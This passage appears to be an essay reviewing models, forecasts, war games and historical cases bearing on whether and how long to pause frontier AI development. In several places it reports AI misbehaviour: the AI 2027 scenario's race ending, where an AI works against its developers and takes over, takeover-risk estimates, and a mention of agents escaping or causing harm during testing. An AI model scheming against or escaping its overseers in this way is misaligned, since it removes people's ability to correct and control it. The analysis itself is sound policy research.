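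The leader's willingness also depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. With the same 90 per cent advantage, a government would race if its rival did, provided it thought the harm from a catastrophe would be slightly smaller than the benefit of victory. Roussel and colleagues assume that both governments know the true harm. They acknowledge that governments may hold different beliefs about it, and that each country's decision results from contests among many people at home. Their example is an American party that favours short-term policies because it wants to win the next presidential election. The formulas do not include such motives, although a national project would answer to people who have them.

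### Slowing down while a rival watches

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, borrows a simple picture from Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk. A developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays within the range it knows how to handle, so it must be able to hold back when its next system would fall outside that range. Racing makes holding back harder and leaves researchers less time to study each generation of systems before the next arrives.

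Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a similar situation as a game between two profit-seeking companies. At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). The level of capability that people can handle safely rises at a fixed speed g, less than 1. Whenever the leading company is above that level, there is some risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at a lower rate β as its rival's does.

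What the companies do depends on λ, which measures how dangerous it is to race ahead from the safe level:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), both companies race, and lasting restraint is impossible.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep to the safe level, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, they can keep to the safe level, and racing without limit is no longer stable.

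The model does not include mergers, but it implies when one would help. When the danger is low, both companies earn more by racing together than by slowing down together, so a single owner with the same aims would race too. In the middle range, two companies can get stuck in a race that both would prefer to avoid, and a single owner could end it. When the danger is high, the companies have enough reason to slow down without merging. A merger therefore matters most in the middle range, unless it also changes what the people in charge care about. The companies in the model ignore the harm to everyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies would slow down more readily if they counted it. A government might count more of this harm than a company does, but the model can't settle that.

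The model also differs from the informal argument on how a leader would use its lead. A leader somewhat above the safe level may pause until its follower and safety research have caught up, then continue at the safe pace, because it expects the follower to slow down as well. If the follower will race regardless, pausing is less attractive. In one example with such a follower, the leader would earn 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing, measured relative to its initial profits. If safety research is far enough behind, the leader never pauses, because it would give up too much growth by waiting while its existing systems remained dangerous. A purely self-interested leader might therefore refuse to stop when safety research was furthest behind.

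Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in this model. Suppose safety advances at half of full racing speed, and companies reveal their progress only when they deploy a model six months later. A company that secretly raced would gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress before its rival noticed. When the danger is in the middle range, the companies may be able to restrain each other only if the delay in noticing is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies, so that each learns about the other's progress sooner.

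In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, teams take the fewest risks when nobody knows how capable anyone is. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent under complete ignorance and 67 per cent when everyone knows everything. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't react to each other, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them to cut safety. Companies in the 2026 model can use the information to punish a rival for speeding up. The 2026 model is closer to present conditions, since companies release new AI systems every few months and watch one another closely. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the race was safer when countries knew each other's capabilities than when each knew only its own, except when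 a small advantage nearly decided the race.

This matters for a single national project, because its secrecy would make it harder for China to tell whether it had really paused.

### How long the pause should last

Even a project with no rivals would have to decide when to resume. Bostrom (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026) weighed the risk of launching too early against the number of people who would die during a delay. He assumed that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence, if it went well, would reduce their death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy unless it had more than about a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone.

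Waiting is a third option, and it makes sense as long as safety research reduces the risk quickly enough to make up for the deaths in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

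If the risk starts at 20 per cent and halves each year, the formula gives a wait of about two and a half years, by which time the risk is 3.4 per cent. If it falls by only 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about eight months, because waiting longer would achieve too little, and the remaining risk is still nearly 19 per cent. If it falls by 90 per cent a year, about 15 months is enough. The waits are longest when the starting risk is very high and research reduces it steadily but fairly slowly.

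Bostrom then allowed the speed of safety research to change over time. Before the critical systems exist, researchers have to work with weaker ones. He assumes that once they have the critical systems, progress is very fast for weeks or months, fast for about a year after that, and then gradually slows. Under these assumptions, the best policy is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the threshold quickly and pausing there for some months or a few years.

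This gives some support to consolidation, since an eight-month lead would cover the most valuable part of the pause, even if not all of it. But the burst of progress is an assumption. Bostrom also counts only the interests of people alive today. In earlier work that included future generations, he found that very long delays could be best if they made human extinction less likely.

He assumes that the whole risk of catastrophe comes at launch, by which he means large-scale deployment, so developers can study the finished system for as long as they like without that risk. This assumption is doubtful if a system could escape or cause serious harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did on a smaller scale in July 2026. If internal use is itself dangerous, hurrying to the threshold is much riskier than it is in his model, and the pause may need to begin before developers train the system.

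The calculation also leaves out rivals, though Bostrom discusses them separately. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to pause, because the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He worries that a government moratorium could last too long or push AI work into the military. A government-run national project might have both the longer lead and the military emphasis.

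Most of these models assume that the players know where the danger begins. Bostrom relaxes this assumption in one version, in which developers don't know how risky their system is and have to rely on imperfect tests. A system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe passes any single test four times out of five. The tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. The best policy is to launch sooner after repeated passes and later after failures. Bostrom adds that the tests' value depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

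Bostrom also notes that a paused project might never resume, a failure that the rest of this literature mostly ignores. Its leaders could decide each year that one more year of research was worth having. Competition would probably prevent this, but a project with no competitors could delay indefinitely. Bostrom thinks this danger is greatest with a single dominant developer or an international body that has broad control over the timing.

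## Forecasts and war games: how much time a pause buys and who calls it

A six-week pause may delay dangerous AI by less than six weeks, because a company that halts one activity and carries on with the rest will still make some progress. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, has tried to estimate how much progress, using a simulation described in its *AI Futures Model* (2025).

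### How the delay estimates work

The simulation follows a leading company whose AI gradually takes over its research. It measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so doubling either one counts as the same amount of progress. In most of the group's runs, software accounts for the larger part of the progress.

AI takes over the coding first. To estimate when AI could do all of a company's coding, the group started with measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a coding task's length by how long it takes people, then finds how long a task can be before AI usually fails at it. Nobody knows what task length would correspond to full automation, so in August 2026 the group added other evidence, such as how much AI already speeds up engineers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5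 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

Somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running and what to learn from them, a skill the group calls research taste. Once AI matches the best human researcher's taste, the company no longer needs human researchers. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, but good ideas also become harder to find. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh this, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. Otherwise, the acceleration fades until the company gets more chips.

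The group runs the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities and reports the median date. It can then add a restriction and see how far the date moves. Some of the values come from data, but the group describes the rest as "intuitive guesses".

### What different delays achieve

In December 2026, Lifland used the model to assess a delay Anthropic had just announced. The company had put off one large training run by at least six weeks to improve its security and the alignment of its next model. According to the model, this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because staff and their existing AI keep improving the software in the meantime and the training run starts with better methods. Lifland thinks the true delay to dangerous capabilities is slightly longer.

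*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing the same six weeks as "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He and Lifland are measuring different things. Six weeks may be a real commercial sacrifice if it delays the next product. But if the model is right, the pause barely reduced Anthropic's research lead and gained the world very little time.

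A waiting period, during which a company may not use its newest model to build better ones, achieves more. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long this would delay superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and Lifland reported results for two earlier milestones.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait | Estimate by |
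|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) | Lifland |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) | Gould and Bostock |

The later milestones slip further because the delays accumulate. Each new model starts helping with research later than it would have, so its successor is late too and then has to wait as well. But Gould and Bostock point out that the company keeps working during each wait with the best model it is already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse.

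The mathematician Olle Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. If all research stopped for 14 days after each one, the pauses would total 84 days. The model's 37 days is less than half of that. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer inadequate. Lifland views it more favourably, partly because it lets a company practise.

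All these figures are medians from wide distributions. Lifland also assumed, generously by his own account, that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A company that could exempt minor updates would presumably lose less time. The two sets of results come from the same model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The model has also badly underestimated how much AI would speed up research. The December 2025 version predicted that coding would be fully automated in 2032, several years later than the group's previous model had predicted. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three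 months earlier, the chance of that was below 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

Errors of that size distort a forecast of dates more than an estimate of delay, because they affect the runs both with and without the restriction. They still affect the estimate of delay, since limiting the use of new models slows progress more when AI does more of the research.

A single project's choice of what to halt can matter more than its freedom to halt it. A merged American project that postponed one training run while its researchers kept working might gain a few days, like Anthropic. To gain a month for each month it waited, it would have to stop nearly all the work that makes AI more capable.

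A single project might be able to pause for longer than the American lead suggests. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, put the gap in capability at four to eight months, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress halted. Chinese developers make much of their progress by copying American algorithms and training on the answers of American models. Without new American models to learn from, they would have to find more of the improvements themselves. Pausing could even lengthen the lead at the most dangerous levels, if the United States used the time to stop China from stealing its models. A year is about four months longer than the pause in the earlier example, and several companies halting together would have as much time as a merged project.

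### Whether a year would be enough

Amodei hopes an extra year or two of research on current models would greatly reduce the risk. In his November essay, he went further and said the right choices could make the risks "very small".

The waiting period would not provide the time Amodei asks for, since even the 126-day delay to superintelligence is only about a third of a year. He also proposes other measures and would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially, so this objection applies more to the initial length of the wait than to his whole plan.

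Lifland and his colleagues agree that a year is worth having but disagree about how much danger would remain at the end of it. In an illustration of how risk limits might work, the AI Futures Project supposed that AI would take 18 months at full speed to get from automating coding to outperforming the best experts at virtually everything. It put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 per cent if nobody slowed down, and at around 40 per cent if American regulators made companies proceed as carefully as they could while staying ahead of China. The group offered the figures only as an example and says it is highly uncertain about them. Nearly halving the risk would be a large benefit, but the remaining risk would still be high. That is why the group wants an agreement with China, which it thinks could provide years or even decades of extra time.

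Neither side has shown that its estimate of the time needed is right. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that care and moderate caution will be enough. The AI Futures Project's estimate of "many years" is also a judgement, and the speed of the research it covers could change a great deal once AI does most of it.

A merger would help most if the necessary pause were longer than the leading company's lead over its rivals but shorter than the country's lead over China. The leading company could manage a shorter pause by itself, and a longer one would need China's cooperation.

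### How late a pause can be called

A pause also has to start before AI is improving too quickly for anyone to react. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this possibility in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. Their argument turns on how much better AI software becomes for a given increase in research effort. Suppose that every time the total research effort doubles, the efficiency of the software doubles r times. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software also means more or better AI researchers, which feeds back into the effort. In the simplest version of this model, each doubling of efficiency takes

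2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. If r is 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 19 per cent longer than the last, and progress slows. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 29 per cent less time. Eth and Davidson argue from past improvements in algorithms that the feedback could be strong enough for progress to accelerate.

Suppose r is 2 and the first doubling takes three months. If officials need two months to agree that AI has crossed the threshold, the software improves by less than one doubling while they talk. If they start the same two-month discussion after three doublings, the software doubles more than twice before they finish, so the same delay allows several times as much progress.

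Real acceleration would eventually meet other limits. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes several in its calculation, such as the distance to the best software that is physically possible and the diminishing returns from having many AI researchers work at once. Some researchers doubt that software could accelerate by itself. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better algorithms depend on growing investment in compute, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. In one of its projections, AI reaches 80 per cent reliability on month-long tasks seven years later if compute grows more slowly. If that model is closer to the truth, a project could slow AI a great deal just by not adding chips, and would have much longer to decide.

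Eth and Davidson recommend watching for early signs of acceleration and putting technical safeguards in place before automating research. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can do all of a company's coding, which comes before it can do all the research. It warns that governments planning to wait for that point may change their minds, or may reach agreement only after AI has passed a more dangerous milestone. But *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that an early pause would freeze development at a stage when safety work achieves less, and leave people knowing less about when the critical period will come. It argues that limits regulators can tighten or loosen are better than a complete halt at a date chosen in advance.

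There may not be long to decide whether to pause. In November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues all forecast that AI would probably fully automate AI research in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed it down. Jurkovic (2026) concluded in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that many of the cases that would otherwise go wrong require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

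The writer Ramez Naam thinks such forecasts exaggerate what AI can do outside tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, extrapolations from METR's tests implied that AI could handle tasks 33 times as long as those it managed in OpenAI's real work, and 41 times as long as in Google's. This is strong evidence against reading the test results literally, but weaker evidence against METR's November finding about the speed of progress at Anthropic, because AI that fails at long, messy projects can still speed up research by doing many short tasks.

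If the short forecasts are right, a single chain of command would be more valuable, because a few weeks of argument would do more harm, but there would also be less time to create one. Aschenbrenner expected the companies to merge by 2027 or 2028, and Lifland's group now expects fully automated research in 2027. Officials who began a merger today could easily spend the critical months reorganising laboratories, negotiating with shareholders and moving staff. If Naam is right that there is more time, a merger looks more practical, but so do the alternatives.

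### One scenario with two endings

The forecasts leave out the people who would have to call the pause, but *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, includes them. In it, a fictional American developer, OpenBrain, leads a Chinese rival, DeepCent. According to a discussion under *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026. By the summer of 2027 it has stolen one of OpenBrain's models and is two months behind.

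OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest AI is working against them, and a committee of executives and government officials has to decide what to do. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using the AI because it fears losing to China. The AI builds a successor that serves its own aims and eventually takes over. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts the AI, and researchers replace it with models that are easier to monitor. The government transfers rival companies' compute to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

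This is close to the argument for consolidation. With its rivals' chips, OpenBrain can slow down even though DeepCent is only two months behind. But in both endings the committee starts with the same company, the same evidence and the same lead. OpenBrain gets the chips after the committee decides to slow down, and they make that decision easier to sustain. If OpenBrain had received the chips first and the committee had then voted to race, OpenBrain would have raced with more compute.

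*AI 2027* describes a coherent series of events leading to a successful slowdown, but it can't show how likely that series is. If an ending depends on ten events, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole ending has about an 11 per cent chance. Adding vivid details makes a story less probable, even though it becomes easier to believe. The reading notes *CAIAC Papers Week 3* (2025) describe the two endings of *AI 2027* as boundary cases, with neither put forward as the likely outcome. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* similarly uses scenarios as contrasting futures for officials to test policies against, and notes that the real future will contain parts of several.

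Lifland and his colleagues say the acceleration due to AI is now about five months ahead of the scenario. The gap with China has so far been close to the six months in the scenario's early chapters. One participant in the forum discussion compared scores on a general index of capability and noted that an American model had first beaten the score of a Chinese model released on 23 October 2026 on 23 April. Mo Abu Baker, who started the discussion, argues that American companies could therefore slow down for a month without losing the lead. In the scenario, however, the gap shrinks because of theft, and comparing released models can't rule that out.

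Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, so a story like this might influence the choice it describes. Two of its writers, Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, have since moved away from the arrangement in its hopeful ending. In 2026, they joined four others in proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries.

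### Letting people play it out

In a war game, several people make the decisions that a scenario's author would otherwise make alone. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) described an early version of the best-known war game on this subject, after 30 events. Participants take on the roles of people or organisations and try to act as they realistically would. The designers hoped to find plausible futures and critical decisions, and to teach players about AI strategy. They argued that role-play has a good record of helping with forecasts in fields such as business and politics, but it doesn't follow that it works for a technology nobody has built yet.

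The game became *Intelligence Rising*. Its players act for governments and AI companies as increasingly powerful systems arrive. Most of their decisions are policies they make up, so a player could order a pause, propose a treaty or take over a company. A facilitator then decides what happens.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew on the experience of three people who had run the games. They reported that races between the players were destabilising and that the interests of companies and governments were hard to reconcile. Players repeatedly turned to international agreements, but doubts about whether those agreements would hold also recurred. A government-run project would remove some of the conflict between company and government, at least in theory, but players representing other countries would still have the same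 reasons for distrust.

The game's designers made these observations, and their paper acknowledges that facilitators push the story in particular directions, both deliberately and unintentionally. Suppose a player representing the United States orders a six-month halt. The facilitator has to decide whether China overtakes the American project, whether researchers make any progress on safety, and whether the companies secretly continue. If the facilitator thinks pauses are dangerous, the halt may fail, and players who have seen that happen will be less willing to try another.

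Players also risk nothing by stopping, whereas a real official might fear losing an election or a war, and a real executive might lose a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The games are therefore more informative when players race anyway than when they show restraint.

Organisers could test the effect of consolidation by giving the same ambiguous warning to two sets of players, one running a single national project and the other running several companies. They could fix China's progress in advance, repeat the game with many groups, and record how often and for how long each kind of group stopped. *Intelligence Rising* gives up that control so that players can try whatever they think of, which makes it better for finding unexpected moves than for comparing two ways of organising AI development.

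## Historical cases: single projects and divided fields that were asked to stop

Some scientists and officials have had to decide whether to stop work when wars, careers and budgets were at stake. Some of them worked inside a single project, and others in fields where many groups worked independently. Every case differs from AI in important ways.

### The Manhattan Project after the German threat had gone

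The United States set up the Manhattan Project in 1942 to build an atomic bomb, and many of its scientists joined because they feared Germany would build one first. The Army ran the project under General Leslie Groves, who answered to the Secretary of War and the president, so the scientists could advise but had no power to stop the work.

In November 1944, an Allied intelligence team searched the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was not close to having a bomb. The Manhattan Project didn't slow down. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test took place in July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

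Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, did leave. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. When it became clear late that year that Germany had given up on building a bomb, Rotblat asked to go home to Britain. Security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He could easily disprove it, and the intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless, but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. His colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

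Rotblat asked others why they had stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. He was writing about forty years later, so his account is weak evidence of how common each motive was. But all of these motives outlasted the German threat that had justified the project's haste, and the war and the bomb test were still unfinished.

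The project handled one technical danger better. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might start nuclear fusion in the air's nitrogen, and that the reaction could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, took this seriously enough to cross the country to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. The physicist Hans Bethe checked the assumptions and found the danger extremely unlikely. Later calculations, which Teller and two colleagues wrote up in 1946, showed that the burning air would lose energy by radiation faster than the reaction could supply it, so the reaction would die out.

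Compton said in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, though it is unclear whether anyone set such a limit at the time. The scientists raised the problem early, and their leaders listened. They could also settle it using known physics, but nobody yet has a comparable way to predict how a new AI model will behave. However, the people building the bomb also judged its risk, and no outsider could check their work.

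### The hydrogen bomb

After the war, Congress gave a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, a monopoly over American nuclear weapons development. For four years this single national project had no foreign rival with a bomb, and it put little effort into the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", a far more powerful weapon based on fusion. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out programme to build the Super.

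The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, estimated that a determined effort to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. It saw no limit to the bomb's explosive power except the difficulty of delivering it. None of the eight members present supported the programme. Six wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge against it.

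The committee answered the fear of falling behind by arguing that if the Soviet Union built and used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of ordinary atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi added that other countries could probably detect a test even without inspectors. The United States could therefore have stopped this line of work without depending on Soviet honesty or on a lead in the Super.

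The proposed halt was narrow. The committee also recommended more production of nuclear material, battlefield atomic weapons, and research on "boosters", which use a little fusion to strengthen an ordinary bomb. Some of that work would later have been useful for a hydrogen bomb. The committee saw no way to tell whether a design would work without building and exploding it, so the United States couldn't have fully studied the weapon before deciding whether to have it.

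The commissioners were divided, and they acknowledged in a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* that they couldn't finally resolve the question. The decision belonged to President Truman. According to the Commission's chairman, Truman met with his advisers for a few minutes on 31 January 1950 and asked whether the Russians could build the weapon. They said yes, and he ordered the work to go ahead. Seven months later, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) still left open whether any such weapon was feasible.

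The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York judged in hindsight that the committee had been basically correct. But American restraint may not have led to Soviet restraint. Soviet physicists had started work on the weapon before Truman's decision, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of weakness.

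This case supports part of the argument for consolidation. American work on the Super was slow while the United States had the only atomic bomb and sped up when a rival appeared, much as Bostrom would predict. But the rival was foreign, and putting all American work under one agency did not remove it. Consolidation did make the decision simple, because one man could have ordered a halt. He chose to go ahead with the crash programme even though his technical advisers unanimously opposed it.

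Oppenheimer's resistance to the hydrogen bomb weakened after Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design in 1951, which Oppenheimer later called "technically sweet". The moral objections had not changed, but the bomb was now more likely to work. A project that pauses because of a technical problem may well resume once that problem is solved.

### The launch of Challenger

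NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 was much smaller. Delaying the launch by a few hours or days would have done little harm, and no enemy was about to overtake the agency.

The shuttle's booster rockets were built in sections, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to seal. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and the forecast for launch morning was about 26°F (−3°C). On a conference call the evening before, Thiokol recommended waiting for warmer weather.

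According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center then challenged the engineers' data. One said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the company's advice. Another complained that such a rule might prevent them from launching until April. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took half an hour. Two engineers kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers reversed the recommendation.

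Lund explained that Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that its rockets were ready to fly. That night he and his colleagues were instead trying to prove that the rocket would fail, and they couldn't. NASA's reviews normally put the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as the MAGIC proposal would, but the managers reversed it in one evening without changing any rules.

The Marshall managers considered the matter settled and didn't report it to their superiors. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had never heard of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he wouldn't have launched if he had known. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the call.

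The Presidential Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pushed for this particular launch, but the agency was under pressure to fly often. It had promised its customers a busy schedule and was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990, though nine in 1985 had already strained its staff and spare parts. The House Committee on Science and Technology held Congress and the administration partly responsible for this pressure. In a recommendation reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the Commission blamed the country's reliance on the shuttle as its main way into space for "relentless pressure" to fly more often, and advised against relying on a single launch system again. This is especially relevant to a single AI project, because stopping a project that everyone depends on delays everyone.

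The shuttle did have some competition from Europe's Ariane rocket, which was after the same commercial satellites. And a decision by middle managers late at night is a poor model of a government considering a pause for months. After the accident, NASA grounded the whole fleet for more than two and a half years, which shows that a single agency can stop completely once the danger is undeniable. But the sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) discusses, found that schedule pressure and poor communication between the agency's layers again contributed to the loss of a shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003.

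### Biologists halt their own experiments

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. They usually used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some scientists worried that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics.

The first group to stop did so alone and lost its lead. In 1971, Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, was planning to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*. She dropped the experiment after a scientist at another institution protested. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that another of Berg's students, John Morrow, then worked with two scientists outside the group, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, to copy frog DNA in bacteria in 1973.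 Berg learned of it afterwards and was upset because his laboratory had lost its claim to be first. The frog experiment was safer than the one Mertz had given up, so her restraint still affected what researchers did.

A joint halt followed in July 1974, when Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Other work with recombinant DNA could continue. The eleven signatories, who included Cohen and Boyer, admitted that the risks were potential rather than demonstrated. The halt was to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them, and the letter called for an international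 conference early the next year.

The scientists who called for the recombinant DNA moratorium had no legal power to enforce it, and nobody was inspecting laboratories. Many scientists objected, yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed. Berg (2004) uses the same words in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, though he had organised the moratorium and had reason to remember it favourably. Scientists had to publish their experiments to get credit for them, so secretly breaking the moratorium would have gained them little.

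About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, seven months after the letter. They agreed, though not unanimously, to resume most experiments under precautions that matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to airlocks and compulsory showers, and kept a ban on a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs. The meeting also encouraged scientists to breed weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The American rules of 1976 required some experiments to use strains of which only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside.

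Those rules came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that paid for most of the research and could withdraw its funding. The field had many independent laboratories but one dominant funder, so it was less divided than it looks. Congress considered several bills but passed none.

Commercial interest soon tested the arrangement. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium, on behalf of Cohen and Boyer. In early 1977, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that they kept working with the results for weeks after discovering the mistake before eventually destroying them. Boyer's company, Genentech, legally avoided the rules by building the insulin gene artificially.

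The moratorium was short, covered only some experiments and came before most of the commercial investment. Berg doubted that the method would work for later disputes, because these involved economic self-interest and people had already taken sides. Hundreds of millions of experiments have since caused no documented harm to public health, so the biologists never had to maintain a halt in response to strong evidence of danger. AI companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake are more like the groups racing to make insulin in 1977 than the laboratories that paused in 1974.

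### Three governments stop testing nuclear weapons

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 without signing a treaty. Each government controlled all the weapons work in its own country, so the halt required only three decisions. People around the world were alarmed by radioactive fallout, while weapons designers wanted to keep testing.

Scientists from both sides had met in Geneva that summer and agreed that a network of about 180 monitoring stations could detect most explosions, but nobody built it during the moratorium. Existing instruments could detect large tests in the atmosphere from thousands of kilometres away, but a small underground explosion could be mistaken for an earthquake. Neither side could therefore be certain the other had stopped completely, though both knew a major series of tests would be obvious.

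President Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear testing for a year from 31 October 1958. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November and then stopped as well. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to resume unless the West did. France, which had not agreed to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain continued their pause.

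The moratorium ended during a confrontation over Berlin. The Soviet government announced at the end of August 1961 that it would test again, and did so on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made. Such a series takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have started during the moratorium. People fear a similar overhang from an AI pause. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks after the first Soviet test.

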